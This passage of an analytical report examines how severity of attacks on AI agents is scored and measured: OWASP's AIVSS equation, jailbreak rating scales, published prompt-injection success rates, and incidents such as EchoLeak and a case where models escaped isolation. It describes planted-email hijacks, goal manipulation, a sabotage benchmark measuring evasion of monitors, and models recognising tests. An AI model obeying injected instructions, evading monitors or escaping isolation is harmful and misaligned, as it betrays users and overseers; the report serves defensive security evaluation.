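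| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses ordinary language to look things up, not to act | Ordinary language directly drives plans and tool use |
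| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Full records of its decisions | Partial records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
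| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed setup | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The ten values add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. All the factors count equally, so giving an agent long-term memory adds as much as giving a read-only agent control of a company's cloud systems. An agent's access can also raise the score twice, once through the CVSS ratings for damage to other systems and again through the tools factor.

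OWASP's equation has two steps. The first produces the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the amount that the agent's features add to the CVSS score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor

The first bracketed term is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The agent's features can close some or all of that gap, so they can add up to 7.9 points to a flaw that scores 2.1 but no more than 0.6 to one that already scores 9.4.

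The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed instructions exist, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language and take little technical work to reuse. It recommends 0.97 as the default.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Defences count as strong if the organisation has tested them and can consistently enforce them in real use. The default is 1.00, so a developer must show that its defences work before claiming a lower score. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same bands as CVSS, from Low to Critical.

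### A worked example

In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant starts giving inaccurate answers, and the software that monitors its behaviour doesn't detect the change.

OWASP first calculates the CVSS score. The attacker needs no account and can act over the internet, but the attack is complex and requires active user interaction. It does minor damage to confidentiality and integrity, and none to availability or to other systems. These ratings give a base score of 2.1, which is Low.

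The assistant gets 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. It gets 0.5 for autonomy, because the attack needs a continuing conversation, and 0 for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction. The factor sum is therefore 6.5. With a working demonstration and no effective defences, the rest of the calculation is:

1. Room left above the CVSS score: 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
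2. AARS: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98095
3. AIVSS before rounding: (2.1 + 4.98095) × 1.00 = 7.08095
4. Final score: 7.1, which is High

More than two thirds of the score comes from the agent's features. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent before trying to patch the flaw, which is sensible for prompt injection because nobody can yet patch it completely. If the company removed the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself, the factor sum would fall to 4.5 and the score to 5.5, or Medium.

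The example also shows how much the result depends on the scorer's judgement. OWASP gives the assistant the full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. But OWASP's rubric reserves the full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow or run code, and this assistant has no relevant tools. A stricter scorer might give it half a point, which would lower the score to 6.7 and the rating to Medium.

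The CVSS part also has a problem. OWASP rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but CVSS uses that metric for people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the base score. Two careful scorers could therefore reach different results, one above 7.1 and one below it.

### What the scores can distinguish

OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores ranging from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. High scores are expected because OWASP chose scenarios that involve serious agent risks, but a company whose findings all scored this high would get little help from AIVSS in deciding which to fix first.

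In OWASP's own examples, the agent's features barely change the order of findings, although OWASP says they can change it significantly. They separate two scenarios that were tied at 9.4 and swap only one pair. A failure that spreads between agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack that rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both end up Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent.

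The mitigation factor has a larger effect. Even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 scores only 6.7 if the defences are strong, so no strongly defended agent can be rated above Medium. In another of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the water supply. The score is 9.2 without effective defences. Strong defences would lower it to 6.1, below the CVSS base score of 6.9, which OWASP describes as a floor.

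The final AIVSS score is closer to a rating of risk than of severity, because strong defences lower it even when a successful attack would be just as harmful. The CVSS damage ratings it builds on are a better guide to how bad the outcome could be.

Those ratings are coarse. In its water treatment example, OWASP rates the damage to integrity and availability as high in the agent's own system and as none in any other system, which seems to conflict with its advice to count everything the agent can reach. The score also doesn't depend on how many people lose their water or for how long. Like CVSS, AIVSS has no figure that a developer could compare with SB 53's thresholds.

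### OWASP's caveat and its survey

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across findings, because the scores are ordinal. It advises relying on the severity bands and ignoring small differences within a band.

This is good advice about using the scores, but the equation that produces them is open to the same objection as the CVSS 3.1 formula. The bands are also less reliable than the advice implies, since half a point on one factor changed the rating in the example above. Two scorers could easily give the same agent a 6.8 and a 7.2, a difference that OWASP considers meaningful because it crosses a boundary. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC for agents, to be used alongside the bands.

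In December 2025, OWASP surveyed project contributors on the relative severity of its ten categories of agent risk. They ranked access control failures highest, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Tool misuse, memory manipulation and attacks on groups of agents ranked in the upper middle. Failures that spread between agents and untraceable actions ranked lower, apparently because respondents saw them as consequences of other failures.

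The survey rankings and the scores in the worked examples differ in places. Goal manipulation ranked near the top of the survey but has the lowest score of the ten examples. Spreading failures ranked near the bottom but scored 9.4. The rankings and scores don't directly contradict each other, because each example covers a single scenario and respondents judged whole categories. Still, the survey offers little support for the particular scores.

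OWASP calls the survey "an external validation signal", although the respondents had contributed to the project. It also reports that the average ratings differed by at most 31% of the available range, and takes this as support for scoring many connected factors. The same result could mean that the respondents disagreed and their answers averaged out, or that they found the categories hard to tell apart.

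### Whether scorers agree

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) independently tested AIVSS in *Beyond the Mandate*, a study of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The team identified 48 threats to the protocol, and one researcher scored them with AIVSS. Eight people from universities and industry then rated threats from a sample of 25. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated ten of the other twenty.

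The participants chose values for the CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores, so any disagreement came from judgement rather than arithmetic errors. In 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%), the result fell in the same severity band as the original score.

Some of that agreement could be due to chance, especially if most threats belong in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

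Scoring was also easier in the study than it would be in ordinary use. Aviv and colleagues told participants which system design to assume for each threat, gave them two practice examples, and supplied a scoring guide written for this protocol. A company scoring its own agent would have to work out much of this itself.

The larger limitation is that the study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplies the result by the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. For one threat, the reuse of a payment authorisation in a simple deployment, a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0 produced a result of 6.3, or Medium. Putting the same numbers into the version 0.8 equation gives 9.3, or Critical. The conversion is rough because the two versions' lists of factors differ slightly, but that difference probably does not explain a change of two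 severity bands.

Under the old AIVSS equation, changing one factor by half a point moves the final score by about 0.24 at most. Under the version 0.8 equation, the same change moves the score by about 0.38 if the flaw's CVSS score is 2.1, but only 0.03 if it is 9.4. Scorers using version 0.8 may therefore agree more often about flaws that CVSS already rates as Critical than about mild flaws, for which AIVSS was supposed to add the most information.

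Even if scorers agreed, their scores could still be wrong. No published study appears to have tested whether higher AIVSS scores predict more attacks or greater harm. OWASP calls the 0.67 mitigation value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

### One flaw at a time

AIVSS scores each flaw separately, and its standard report format has no entry for a chain of flaws. OWASP notes that agents can link flaws together without human help, and it advises companies to look for dangerous combinations when they reassess a system, but it provides no equation for combining the scores.

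The individual ratings can still reflect some effects of a chain. A scorer who knows that a hijacked agent can reach the payroll system can count damage to payroll in the CVSS score, and an agent that works with many others gets a higher factor sum. As with CVSS, this works only if the scorer already knows which systems the chain can reach.

In one demonstration from the payment study, a shopper asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50, and a dishonest merchant gets a properly signed authorisation to charge $80. The attack combines three weaknesses and fails if any one is missing. Aviv and colleagues rated each weakness High, but AIVSS gives no score for the overcharge that the three weaknesses together produce.

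The separate scores would at least have drawn attention to all three weaknesses. A company would be more exposed if a weakness essential to the attack scored Low, because the company might leave it unfixed without knowing what it made possible.

### Bug bounties and ratings for jailbreaks

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws, and a severity scale helps the company decide which reports deserve attention. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that standard security reporting channels often exclude jailbreaks, and that researchers may fear breaking a developer's usage policy by testing for them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even FAR.AI has found that AI companies listen but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, and don't guarantee that they will act on it.

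0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI run by Mozilla, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested AI companies whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. RT reflects how many subjects the technique works on, and FD reflects how dangerous the outputs are. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that worked on every model but applied to only one subject and produced nothing dangerous could score about 4. One that worked on only one of ten models, and so affected one of five companies, could score about 6.7 if its RT and FD were both 1.

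The weight given to breadth makes sense for techniques that attackers can reuse across models, but breadth would be a poor measure of severity for flaws in agent products. A flaw in one company's email assistant could expose millions of mailboxes without affecting any other company.

Anthropic proposed a shared industry scale for rating jailbreaks on June 30, 2026, when it announced the return of its model Claude Fable 5 after a suspension caused by export controls. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the proposal on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing security programme. Anthropic has since published an early draft covering jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Researchers can submit such jailbreaks for Fable 5 through Anthropic's new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting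 security flaws.

The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four ratings:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
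- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four ratings determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if a narrow technique has produced something very dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if the jailbreak can be chained with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse. AIVSS has no way to account for such chains, though this adjustment is entirely at the assessors' discretion.

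Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell. If a jailbroken model had found that flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

OpenAI said on September 1, 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a shared system for rating jailbreaks. It did not name the partners or say whether this was the same effort as Anthropic's. OpenAI does not appear to have published a scale or timetable since.

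### How a jailbreak differs from an agent compromise

The severity of a jailbreak depends mainly on what the model knows how to do and what attackers could already do without it, while the severity of an agent compromise depends more on what the agent can access. If a planted email made an assistant forward confidential messages to a stranger, the capability gain on Anthropic's scale could be zero, and the incident would then be rated CJS-0 however valuable the messages were. Anthropic designed the scale for a different problem, so a developer could adopt the common jailbreak rating and still have no measure of this danger.

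A jailbreak of a widely available model can also be equally useful to attackers regardless of what permissions other customers have given their agents. But a rating for agent compromise would have to change with each deployment, because the possible harm depends on those permissions.

The two problems overlap when an attacker hijacks an agent to use the model's hacking skills. The attacker might need one technique to take control of the agent and another to get past its refusals. The jailbreak scale could then measure the abilities unlocked, and AIVSS could measure some of the access gained, but neither has a formula for combining the two.

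## Tests of how often attacks on agents succeed

AI developers and security companies estimate how often attacks on agents succeed by running their own attacks, because severity scores don't measure this. Testers typically build a simulated workplace, give the agent an ordinary task, plant malicious instructions in something it will read, and check whether it carries them out.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the attacker was, what kind of agent was attacked, how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were on. Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in one of Anthropic's tests and 78.6% in another.

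Models also change quickly, so results for older models may not apply to their successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new versions of the company's strongest models on November 9, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 eight days later. Newer models are not always harder to attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse.

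### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and dots

Before launching its always-on personal agents, called dots, in September 2026, OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI gave it more information than most real attackers would have, including descriptions of the dots' tools and the rules for when a dot must ask its user for permission.

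In one test, each dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs succeeded. In another, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email based on how the dot had handled the previous version. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 separate sequences, and none succeeded.

The rewriting test is the more convincing of the two because each new email went to a fresh agent that hadn't seen the earlier attacks. An agent whose inbox is one-third attacks has good reason to become suspicious, and few users get that much hostile mail.

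Even so, a small success rate could have gone undetected. If the 2,638 attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.11% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts within a sequence were probably related, which increases the uncertainty.

Human testers also attacked dots, often by impersonating coworkers or online services. Hidden instructions generally failed, as did attempts to send data from an OpenAI email address to a Gmail address. But early tests found problems with how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the dots' rules, which fixed these problems in the scenarios it tested, though it acknowledged that some known vulnerabilities remained. OpenAI doesn't give a success rate for the human testers, but their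 findings are a reason to be cautious about treating GPT-Red's failures as evidence that dots are secure.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to test Astra, the model behind dots, against a wider set of indirect attacks. The attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests with the security company Gray Swan showed a smaller improvement. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, as noted in the discussion of Astra's release. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to about 0.6%, a factor of about 3.5.

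Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them, and continued this approach with Astra. A test against GPT-Red therefore uses an attacker similar to the one the model was trained against. Gray Swan's attacks came from a different source, so they better indicate how the models would respond to unfamiliar attackers.

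Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions held between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers presumably hadn't designed them for Astra. In CAISI's earlier experiment, the agent resisted known attacks but failed against new ones. An attacker who could study Astra might therefore succeed more often than the 8.5% suggests.

Gray Swan's competitions are also only partly independent of the developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Gray Swan's paper on one of them (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), as did researchers from the UK and US government institutes that test AI. This involvement probably made the scenarios more realistic, but developers may also have learned from the attacks.

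### Direct and indirect attacks

Models resist instructions typed by a user (direct attacks) much better than instructions hidden in outside material (indirect attacks). OpenAI added figures for both kinds of attack to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on August 3. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times as high.

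One likely reason is that a direct attack comes in the user's message, and the model can learn that this message never overrides the developer's rules. Outside material is harder to handle because the agent needs some of it to do its job. An agent asked to follow the setup guide in a code repository has to act on text written by a stranger and work out which parts go beyond the user's request.

The low average for direct attacks may also understate the risk from attackers who know an especially effective method. GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on the older GPT-5.1. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these attacks succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement but could still be far above 0.05%.

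OpenAI's cheaper models are not consistently easier or harder to attack than its flagship, Sol. In the GPT-5.6 family, indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest model, which made Sol the easiest to attack. The order reversed in the next generation. 鲍's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives robustness scores that correspond to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI used the same test for both generations, Luna became easier to attack through outside material. Someone choosing an agent would therefore need the rate for the exact model it uses.

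### Anthropic's results by type of agent

Anthropic has published separate attack success rates for different kinds of agent. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed when the model worked as a coding agent in a constrained environment, even without added safeguards.

Attacks succeeded much more often against an agent that used a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. This agent worked in a broader and less predictable environment, but the figures don't show how much of the difference that explains.

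OpenAI and Google disclosed less at the time. OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without separating the results by surface or showing the effect of repeated attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 resisted attacks better than its predecessors but didn't give absolute attack success rates. OpenAI has since reported repeated-attempt results for Astra.

Anthropic's later results for coding agents are harder to compare with the February ones. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a June test in which attackers had 200 attempts per scenario and could adapt their methods. The attackers' success rate was 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Both rates are higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6, but the newer models aren't necessarily easier to fool, because the attacks may have become harder to resist. Anthropic does change its tests over time. For example, it used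 a new benchmark for part of its assessment of another model, Claude Sonnet 5.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a Gray Swan benchmark. But Anthropic reports that it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests.

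The table lists the main results. "Not stated" means that the published description doesn't specify the safeguards.

| Model | Attacker | Type of agent | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in dots | GPT-Red, many emails per run | Personal assistant | 16,600 emails in 100 runs | Rules on asking permission | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in dots | GPT-Red, rewriting one email | Personal assistant | 2,638 in 100 sequences | Rules on asking permission | 0% |
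| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Agents reading outside content | Average per attack | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | Chat | Average per attack | Not stated | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Agents reading outside content | Average per attack | Not stated | 3.77% |
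| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive | Coding | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive | Coding | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

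### How far the attacks got

Testers have to decide when an attack counts as a success. An agent may read a planted message, start to engage with it and stop before doing harm. OpenAI's message-board test of Astra, described earlier, separates these stages.

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. A test that counted engagement as a successful attack would have recorded a 27% success rate against Astra, although Astra did nothing harmful.

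Other tests count only the final result. In one, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini send out sensitive data. The test used ten tasks that were absent from GPT-Red's training. The Hacker News reports that GPT-Red succeeded in more cases than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI told it to act as the attacker. This test gives better evidence of a data leak than one that stops once the agent appears to obey, but ten tasks are too few to estimate how often attacks on coding agents succeed in general.

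GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office. According to TechRepublic, Vendy cut its prices, cancelled another customer's order, and offered a product worth over $100 for 50 cents. These attacks led to real actions, but the possible losses were small because Vendy only controlled a vending machine.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It measures whether attackers can steal data, deploy ransomware or manipulate systems without permission. PromptArmor bases the attacks on exploit chains it has found in the real world, so the benchmark comes closer than most to measuring a whole chain.

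PromptArmor also describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such failures, and a benchmark that aims for high success rates doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. But if PromptArmor's description is right, a buyer who looked only at the other benchmarks might have wrongly concluded that nobody could hijack the model.

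### What happens when attackers keep trying

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. After 200 attempts, it rises to 87%.

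Published attack success rates rise much more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth. CAISI's average rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, a level that independent attempts would have reached by the second.

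The main reason is probably that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% on the first attempt, and it is still 1% after 100 attempts. The formula would wrongly give 63%, because it assumes the same 1% chance in every scenario.

The same thing happens with less extreme differences between scenarios. The chance of at least one success rises steeply at first and then levels off as *p* increases, so averaging that chance over easy and hard scenarios gives a lower result than putting the average *p* into the formula (Jensen's inequality). The Opus 4.6 figures would fit a mix in which 78.6% of scenarios had a 22.6% success rate per attempt and the rest were immune. Other mixes would fit too, and two points on a curve aren't enough to tell which is right.

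An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. A real curve could then rise faster than the formula predicts, at least for a while. But an agent may become more cautious after several suspicious messages, or its owner may notice the attack and disconnect it.

Extending a published success rate to more attempts is risky. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of success against Astra in 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, that would rise to about 69% after 200. The actual chance for the same fixed attacks would probably be lower because some scenarios are harder than others, but a persistent attacker who kept inventing new attacks could raise it again.

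Readers also need to know whether a success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer. A system card should report both figures, preferably with the full curve of success rate against number of attempts.

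The risk of a large incident also depends on whether the same attack tends to succeed against many users at once. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 100 people who use the same agent. A 1% success rate could mean that most such emails hijack about one agent each. It could also mean that 99 out of 100 such emails do nothing and the remaining one hijacks every agent. The average number of victims is the same in both cases, but only the second would produce a large incident.

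### From test results to real deployments

These rates mostly measure how likely an attack is to succeed at its first step, getting the agent to obey an outsider. As TechRepublic points out, they are not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how many attackers try, how skilled they are and how often the agent reads something they wrote.

A low success rate can still produce many compromises. Suppose a product has a million users and each user's agent encounters one attack a year. If real attacks succeeded as often as GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Astra, at 0.21%, about 2,100 agents would be compromised annually. If only one agent in a thousand encountered an attack, about two would be.

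Gray Swan's figure for Astra, like CAISI's average, also combines outcomes of very different severity, so a fall from 27.0% to 8.5% could come mostly from preventing the less harmful attacks or mostly from preventing the worst ones. Separate rates for each outcome would be more useful, and testers could easily publish them because they already know what each attack was meant to do.

Even separate attack success rates would apply only to the permissions the agent had in the test. TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations, and testing the connected tools as well as the model. A developer can't test every combination of tools its customers might choose in advance.

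Astra's tendency to recognise tests could also make the measured attack success rates too low. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. 鲍 reports that the GPT-6 models also sometimes mistook obstacles in other safety tests for prompt injections. Such suspicion could make a model more resistant to attack but worse at ordinary tasks. An agent that ignored all outside text would get a perfect score but be almost useless, so an attack success rate should come with a measure of how well the agent does its legitimate work.

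### Whether any developer sets a maximum rate

None of the frontier safety frameworks compared earlier gives an attack success rate above which the developer would withhold an agent. OpenAI's explanation for releasing dots is more informative than most, but it doesn't give a maximum rate either. OpenAI judged deployment appropriate despite known vulnerabilities because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several surfaces. Many were also hard to reproduce.

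This is a judgement about likelihood, and OpenAI's stated reasons don't include how much damage the remaining attacks could do. The condition about permissive instructions is also less reassuring for dots than for other products, since OpenAI designed dots to work on broad goals with little supervision. However, OpenAI did test some dots that were told never to ask for permission, and the revised rules fixed the problems in those scenarios too.

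Anthropic has published a numerical limit for a different danger, sabotage by the model itself. The SHADE-Arena benchmark tests whether a model can complete suspicious tasks without automated monitors noticing, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic listed a score above 60% as one of the conditions under which its conclusions about the model's sabotage risk would no longer hold. Such a score would not automatically block a release, but the limit shows that a developer can commit in advance to a number from an imperfect test.

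A similar limit for prompt injection would have to specify the attacker, the number of attempts and the agent's permissions, because a developer could otherwise meet it by choosing an easier test. The limit would also need regular updates. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative. Almost any new model would now meet a limit based on either test, including one that a determined attacker could still hijack.

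## Reported incidents and disclosed flaws in agent products

Researchers have shown that planted emails could make popular AI assistants leak private data. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools as part of the attack. Such cases can show what attacks cost outside the laboratory, but few are public, and the most expensive one relied mostly on ordinary hacking.

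Four cases have enough published detail to compare. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident differs from the others because no outsider controlled the agents.

| Case | Who was affected | What the AI system could reach | Final harm | Published severity score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Potentially, organisations using Copilot | The organisation's internal content | No known victims | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | Patched |
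| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT Deep Research, 2025 | Potentially, users who connected Gmail | The user's inbox and the web | No known victims | None known | Patched |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Binance | A route to two wallet developers' systems | About $6.3 billion stolen, part of it later frozen | None known | Withdrawals suspended, compromised authorisation revoked |
| OpenAI–Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | The internet, after the models escaped isolation | Break-ins at both companies | None known | Some training paused, controls tightened |

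### EchoLeak and its two scores

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can answer employees' questions using their organisation's internal content. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential material by emailing an employee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, as a combination of the attacker's email, Copilot's access to internal content, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way for data to get out.

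This attack closely resembles the mailbox example at the start of the report, but Aim Security made every step of it work in a real product, under controlled conditions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS 3.1 base score of 9.3, which is Critical, while NVD gave it 7.5, which is High. The two vectors, which Genevois Informatique's *CVE 2025 32711* (2025) and Intruder's *CVE 2025 32711* reproduce, agree on most points. Both scorers thought that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, without difficulty, an account or anyone else's help. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of availability as none. They differed on two metrics:

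| Metric | Microsoft | NVD | Effect of changing only this metric in NVD's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | 7.5 becomes 8.6 |
| Integrity | Low | None | 7.5 becomes 8.2 |

Neither change would make the flaw Critical by itself, but together they take the score to 9.3.

Professional users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues had found the Scope metric especially ambiguous. Microsoft's rating makes sense if Copilot is a separate system from the mailboxes and documents it searches, while NVD's makes sense if they all form one service under one set of permissions.

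NVD's integrity rating is better supported. A rating of Low means an attacker could alter some data, but Microsoft's own title for the flaw is "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and its description mentions only disclosure.

A third metric, user interaction, could have changed both scores. Both scorers rated it as none because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But according to a post collected by Intruder, the email did nothing until somebody asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. Counting that as user interaction would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, which is Medium. CVSS 4.0 handles this better because it has a separate value for users who take part without doing anything unusual.

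The base score also leaves out what Microsoft knew about attacks and fixes. In its full vector, Microsoft rated the exploit as unproven and recorded that an official fix existed, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1. The "unproven" rating seems generous to Microsoft given Aim Security's demonstration. Rating the demonstration as a proof of concept would give 8.4. Both adjusted scores lower the flaw's severity from Critical to High.

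CISA also assessed EchoLeak with its SSVC decision tree. CISA's June 14, 2025 entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, lists no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and a "total" technical impact. Three days earlier, the entry listed the impact as "partial". The change made little practical difference because CISA's tree reserves its most urgent outcome, "Act", for flaws that attackers are already using.

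Disagreements between Microsoft and NVD are fairly common. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (NIST, 2025) puts their level of agreement at 82.2%, below the 95% needed for NIST's top category. A company that suspended any agent with a Critical flaw would have suspended Copilot over EchoLeak if it used Microsoft's score, but not if it used NVD's.

### ShadowLeak and the time before a fix

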